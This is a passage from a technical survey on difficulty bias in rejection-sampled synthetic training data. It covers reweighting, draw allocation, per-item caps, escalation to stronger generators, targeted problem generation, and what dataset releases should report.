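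Feng and colleagues tested one round of filtering on news summaries. They trained Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a dataset, had it summarise all the articles, and compared several ways of selecting from its summaries. Training on the eighth that shared the most words with human-written summaries gave a better model than training on every human-written summary. Selection by Llama-3 did about as well as random selection, even though Llama-3 writes better summaries than Llama-2, so a stronger model is not automatically a better validator. Training on summaries that Llama-2 selected from its own output gave a better model than the original generator. Feng and colleagues note that Llama-2 tended to select summaries that are easy to learn, and that it had new articles to choose from. Over several rounds, the bias towards easy examples could become a problem.

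Yi and colleagues extended this setup to 15 rounds with SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model. With filtering, scores for word overlap with human summaries rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. Without filtering, they fluctuated around the starting value, so filtering improved the scores but there was no collapse for it to prevent. The validator also had a human-written summary for every article, which a team generating new data would not have.

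Qiao and colleagues used a similar word-overlap filter with Llama-2-7B, but took their reference summaries only from technology news. From the early rounds onwards, the resulting models did worse on other topics than models trained on randomly selected summaries. The contrast with Yi and colleagues' results fits the theory, since the main difference was whether the references covered every topic. But the models and selection details also differed, and Qiao and colleagues present their test as a narrow check, not a full benchmark.

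None of these filtering experiments on summaries counted how many different valid outputs survived. Xiong and colleagues saw entropy fall under repeated rejection sampling, which suggests a loss, but this result came from a single training run. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) measured something closer to coverage. Its method builds each round of command-line tasks for AI agents from earlier ones. The share of original seed tasks with surviving descendants fell from 98.3% in round 2 to 60.1% in round 15, an average loss of under 4% of the remaining seeds per round. The tasks stayed varied across subject areas and did not turn into near-copies, so many seeds can disappear before broad measures of diversity show a problem.

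## Ways to correct or limit the bias

Raising the retry cap reduces the bias but takes a lot of compute. Among the other remedies, some generate new examples of the missing kinds, while others only reweight the existing examples.

### Giving hard items more draws

A pipeline that draws several candidates per item can draw more for some items than for others. To get equal numbers of accepted examples per item, it would have to make draws proportional to 1/p. In the running example, that means 40 times as many draws for a hard item as for an easy one.

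Yao and colleagues derive a milder adjustment in GVM-RAFT, their version of iterative rejection sampling fine-tuning. Its aim is to make each training update less noisy. Let n be the number of draws for a prompt, p its pass probability, and G the typical size of the gradient, which measures how strongly one accepted response would change the model. The noise in an update is at most the sum of G²/(p × n) over all prompts. For a fixed total number of draws, this sum is smallest when n is proportional to G/√p. That rule would send many draws to prompts with p close to zero, some of which have a wrong answer key, so the method adds a penalty:

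n ∝ G / √(p + α/p^(β−1))

With the paper's settings, α = 0.001 and β = 2, the number of draws rises as p falls to about 0.03, then drops towards zero as p falls further. If G is the same for every item and the average is eight draws per item, easy items get 5.6 draws, medium items 9.1 and hard items 19. Hard items then make up 1.1% of accepted examples, compared with 0.35% when every item gets the same number of draws, so the allocation alone leaves most of the bias in place.

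The method also has to estimate p from a round of pilot draws. A prompt with no success in the pilot has an estimated p of zero, so the formula gives it no further draws. In the running example, this would happen to 85% of the hard items with eight pilot draws per prompt, and to 52% with 32 draws. Yao and colleagues saw a related pattern in which larger pilots moved more of the budget to hard prompts.

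The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | RAFT++ | RAFT++ with GVM | GRPO | GRPO with GVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.4% | 39.6% | 38.1% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.1% | 49.1% | 49.1% | 49.9% |

The smaller model gained two to three points, and the larger one hardly changed. Training the smaller model with RAFT++ took about half as many update steps with eight draws per prompt, and a quarter as many with 32. These counts exclude the pilot, which was as large as the main round and so doubled the sampling. If generation takes most of the compute, halving the update steps may save very little.

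### Limiting how much each item contributes

Limiting the number of successes kept per item is simpler, because it doesn't require an estimate of p. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five. They sampled 16 responses per list from each model and trained it on the correct ones. A 14-billion-parameter model chose the right program 51.2% of the time when trained on every correct response, and 67.2% when trained on at most five per list. RAFT++ reached 60.4%, and random guessing would score 32.1%. They attribute the 51.2% score to overfitting to easy examples, which supply more correct responses than hard ones.

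In the running example, such a limit nearly restores the balance between easy and medium items but leaves hard ones scarce, because it can't add successes. Hard items were probably less scarce in *Aletheia*, where even a guess is right at least one time in five, so few lists would have ended up with no correct response. The 16-point gain is therefore evidence about the harm from too many easy responses, not from missing hard items.

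A pipeline can also keep every success and divide each one's weight by the number of successes for that item. GVM-RAFT does this when it averages over the accepted responses to a prompt. *ANCORA* (2026) uses the same averaging in reinforcement learning and gives the remaining bias: a prompt's expected contribution is the ideal one multiplied by 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of draws. This factor is φ_N, so the mix of items is the same as in a loop that stops at the first success or after N draws.

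Yao and colleagues prove that dividing by n × p instead of the number of successes would remove this factor. The proof assumes the true p is known. If the pipeline estimates p as the share of the same n draws that passed, n × p equals the number of successes, so the bias remains.

### Reweighting the accepted examples

For a loop that stops at the first success, weighting each accepted example by 1/φ_K corrects the bias exactly. An item of kind x is accepted with probability φ_K(x), so its expected weight is 1 whatever its difficulty, and the weighted mix equals the intended one. In training, the weight can multiply an example's loss or set how often the example is sampled.

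The price is more noise, because a few examples now count for a lot. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²

where w is the weight of each accepted example and the sums run over the whole dataset. It is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give equally precise averages. With weights of 1/φ_K, it comes to the number of requested items divided by the average of 1/φ_K over the intended mix. At K = 1, that average is 0.6/0.8 + 0.3/0.3 + 0.1/0.02 = 6.75, so 10,000 items give an effective sample size of about 1,480.

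| Cap K | Accepted from 10,000 items | Hard examples | Weight of a hard example relative to an easy one | Effective sample size | Attempts per effective example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,720 | 20 | 40 | 1,480 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 8,590 | 96 | 10 | 5,000 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 9,100 | 183 | 5.5 | 6,870 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 9,330 | 332 | 3.0 | 8,330 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 9,870 | 867 | 1.2 | 9,850 | 6.2 |

Weights and retries work best together. Retrying every item until it passes takes 6.75 attempts per example, and so does making a single attempt per item and using heavy weights. Retrying with a cap of 10 and moderate weights takes little more than half as many.

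The effective sample size describes averages over the whole dataset, so it can be misleading about a small category. At K = 1, everything a model learns about hard items still comes from 20 examples. Each counts 40 times as much as an easy example, so the model may memorise them. Capping the weights reduces this risk but brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 10 times the weight of an easy example, the effective sample size at K = 1 rises to about 4,150, but the weighted share of hard items is only 2.7%.

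Weights also amplify validator mistakes. If the validator passes 5% of bad candidates, as in the earlier example, weighting hard items back up to 10% of the data at K = 1 raises the share of bad examples from 3.6% to 11%. A team should check a sample of the most heavily weighted examples by hand.

### Estimating φ_K from the log

The simplest estimate of φ_K is the share of requested items of each kind that end with an accepted example. If 96 of 1,000 hard items pass within five attempts, φ_5 is about 0.096 and the weight is 10.4. This also works for retries with feedback, because it makes no assumption about how attempts are related. The estimate is less reliable for small categories. With 50 hard items instead of 1,000, the pipeline would accept about five, and the estimate would typically be off by more than 40%.

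If retries are independent and items of one kind are about equally hard, the team can estimate p by dividing the number accepted by the number of attempts. For the 1,000 hard items, 96 would be accepted in about 4,800 attempts, which gives an estimate of 96/4,800 = 0.02. The team can then use this estimate to calculate φ_K for a cap it hasn't tried.

A single item's log gives much less information. If an item passes on attempt k, estimating p as 1/k gives too high a value on average. For a hard item with no cap, this estimate averages 0.08, four times the true value. Lipkin and colleagues use a known correction. They keep drawing until they have L + 1 successes, then estimate p as L/(T − 1), where T is the number of attempts. With L = 1, an item whose second success comes on attempt 41 would have an estimate of 1/40. This estimate is right on average, but it requires at least two successes,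 which a capped loop would rarely get from a hard item.

Another option is to predict the pass probability from an item's features. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) did this for an evaluation rather than a training set. Models' written reasoning passed a faithfulness test for 50.7% of all answers but about 58% of correct answers. To correct for this selection, the study predicted correctness from the number of operations in the reasoning that the test could alter, then weighted each correct answer by the inverse of its predicted probability of being correct. The largest weight was 3.83, and the effective sample size was 472.

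The weights removed only 23% of the gap. Estimating the probability separately for each number of operations, without assuming a particular curve, removed 34%. Noise is unlikely to explain the remaining gap, because the weights were not extreme. The number of operations probably captured only part of what made an answer both correct and faithful. Weights in a retry loop have the same limitation, because they restore the mix only for the features used to calculate them. In the earlier example, where only half of the German items can pass, a weight of 2 on each accepted German example restores the share of German by counting the easy half twice.

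Reweighting cannot recover an item that was never accepted, because there is no example to weight. If some hard items passed, they can be weighted to represent those that failed, but this is reasonable only if the two groups differ only by chance. If a category has no accepted examples, its weight is undefined. A team can merge it with a similar category but should state that the original one is missing.

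### Inverse-probability weights in model training

Few studies seem to have tested these weights on fixed synthetic datasets. Cheng and colleagues mention weighting by estimated φ_K as an option for their patient records but did not try it. The closest published uses are in reinforcement learning, where the model generates new responses throughout training.

Standard reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards increases the average pass probability, while MaxRL, the method studied in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), increases the average logarithm of the pass probability. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that using the logarithm divides each prompt's gradient by its pass probability, as the K = 1 weight does. Increasing the average logarithm is also equivalent to raising φ_k for every cap k at once, with a weight of 1/k.

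In *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), a prompt's influence under the standard objective is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. MaxRL divides this by p, which leaves 1 − p. In the running example, a hard prompt has about an eighth of an easy prompt's influence under the standard objective and about five times the easy prompt's influence under MaxRL.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* trained a small model on GSM8K for 50 epochs and tracked the pass rate of each training prompt. With GRPO and a similar method called RLOO, pass rates tended to end up near 0 or 1. With the paper's method, MaxRL, they stayed spread out, so more prompts still provided a training signal. This fits the idea that ordinary training neglects prompts with rare successes, though the test used one small model and easy questions. Prompts with no successful responses still contribute nothing, because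 MaxRL estimates its gradient from a limited number of responses.

*F-GRPO* (2026) uses a gentler weight, (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of sampled responses that are correct and γ controls how much the weight reduces the influence of easy prompts. The weight never exceeds 1, so a single lucky success can't dominate an update.

### Escalating failures to a stronger generator

Retrying failed items with a stronger generator can add new examples, which reweighting can't do. Suppose the pipeline in the running example makes up to five attempts per item, then up to five more on each failed item with a generator that passes 80% of attempts at medium items and 30% at hard ones. Out of 10,000 items, 1,410 would go to the stronger generator, which would make about 3,100 attempts. The hard share of accepted examples would rise from 1.1% to 8.6%. Reaching a similar share with the first generator alone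 would take a cap of about 100 attempts per item and roughly 40,000 additional attempts.

The stronger generator would write 89% of the accepted hard examples, 17% of the medium ones and almost none of the easy ones. Its style could become a marker of difficulty, as with repaired text. Sending it a random sample of easy items too would weaken the link between style and difficulty.

For example, Cheng and colleagues used a cascade from a small to a larger model for patient records. Their elevenfold saving on the larger model assumes that 6% of records are atypical, the lower of their two figures. At the other figure, 25%, the larger model would be called about four times as often and the saving would be closer to threefold.

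The cascade reportedly reduced the failure rate to 4.8%, but this is hard to reconcile with the other reported results. Typical records never go to the larger model, and the small model still fails on 11% of them after ten attempts. If the 4.8% refers only to atypical records, a single call to the larger model must have succeeded about 94% of the time, but its first-attempt success rate on such records is 18%. The cascade is a sensible design, but these figures don't reliably show how well it works.

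A cheaper form of escalation changes the prompt instead of the model. Cheng and colleagues added three accepted examples of similar atypical records to the small model's prompt. The share of atypical records accepted within ten attempts rose from 58% to 74% (the paper also gives a failure rate of 29.1%, which would imply 71%). The prompts are longer, and the method can't be used until at least one such record has passed. New records may also resemble the examples too closely, which would restore the category's share of the dataset but reduce variety within it.

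Giving the generator the correct answer as a hint, as STaR did, is riskier. In preliminary tests by Yao and colleagues, models often wrote faulty reasoning and then stated the answer they had been given. Checking the final answer can't catch this, because the hint supplied that answer.

### Writing new items near the failures

If an item keeps failing, the pipeline can request more items of the same kind. This restores the category's share, but the new items are no easier to solve. At K = 5, the running example would need about 9,400 additional hard items to replace the 904 that failed, and each accepted example would still take the usual 50 attempts. Two recent methods, both built for reinforcement learning, instead generate easier items related to the failures.

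*SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) first trains a model briefly on existing mathematics problems to find its weaknesses. A problem counts as a weakness if the model gets fewer than half of its responses right in every pass through the data and its accuracy on the problem falls over time. For a 32-billion-parameter model, 1,905 of 17,545 problems met both conditions.

Another model then lists the concepts behind each failed problem, such as "distance and midpoint formulas in 3D space", and writes new problems from combinations of concepts within the same branch of mathematics. Branches with higher failure rates get more new problems. The method uses only the concepts, so a wrong answer in the original answer key does not directly affect the new problems.

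The pipeline generated a million new problems and discarded most of them. A quality check removed 78.35% of those it examined. The pipeline also removed problems for which a strong model's most common answer made up less than half of its responses. Finally, it kept only problems that the model in training solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

The comparison model continued training on the original problems for the same number of steps. The new problems raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 46.7% to 56.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 60.7% to 68.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Single runs on two AIME tests with 30 problems each inflate these averages. Using the paper's averages over 32 runs for AIME, the gain shrinks from 10.0 to 8.3 points for the smaller model and from 7.7 to 4.3 points for the larger one.

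The experiment does not separate the benefit of targeting weaknesses from that of having more problems. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues selected equal numbers of problems from an existing collection, either at random or for their similarity to the failures. The targeted problems led to higher accuracy. A team with a large pool of unused problems could therefore start by selecting from it instead of generating new ones.

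The difficulty filter makes the replacements easier than the items they replace. If it samples eight responses per problem and requires two to six to be correct, it would keep 74% of medium items in the running example but only 1% of hard ones. This may suit training, since the model has to succeed sometimes to learn, but it doesn't restore the intended mix. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the generated problems may be too simple to challenge a strong model. When a 14-billion-parameter model did every step itself, including writing the problems, the average gain was only 1.2 points, and its AIME results, measured over 32 runs, got worse.

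*S3-R1* (Goel, Udathu et al., 2026) applies the idea to questions that require searching several documents. A trained model answers each question five times, and the pipeline ranks the questions by average score minus the variance of the scores. A question answered perfectly once in five attempts therefore ranks as low as one the model never gets right. For each of the 10,000 lowest-ranked questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a different question about the same documents.

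The check tests whether the new question can be answered with the available tools. Gemini answers it once from the correct documents and once from the 40 documents that a keyword search returns, and the pipeline keeps the question if the two answers largely agree. This removes questions whose evidence the search can't find, but it also removes questions that Gemini answers inconsistently, so the check introduces its own selection bias.

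With the new questions added to its training data, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 60.5% of CofCA questions correctly at least once in eight attempts, up from 52.1% without them. On MuSiQue, the source of the training questions, the share rose only from 44.8% to 46.0%. Training on unverified questions gave worse results, and training on questions based on randomly chosen originals became unstable after about 300 steps. The model did not learn at all from the new questions alone, so they could not replace the original data.

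### What a dataset release should report

Most of these remedies depend on records of what failed, and users of a released dataset can apply them only if the developers publish those records. The most useful summary is a table of counts for each kind of item. For the running example with K = 5, it would look like this:

| Kind of item | Requested | Accepted | Discarded | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
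| Easy | 6,000 | 5,998 | 2 | 7,498 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 2,496 | 504 | 8,319 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 96 | 904 | 4,804 |

These counts let a user calculate the yield, accepted mix, pass probabilities and weights. The table should use categories from the request and include any that have no accepted examples.

The release should also state the retry cap, whether retries used feedback, any limits on length or time, and the validator's version and threshold. It should break down failures by reason for each kind of item. For each accepted example, the data should include which attempt passed and which generator wrote it, so users can check whether repaired or escalated text differs from the rest.

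Developers should also release the discarded items, unless they contain private or dangerous material. Cheng and colleagues log every record that still fails after its last attempt, partly so that users can judge whether the gaps matter for their purpose. Others can also check the discarded items for wrong answer keys and impossible requests, and retry the rest with a better generator.
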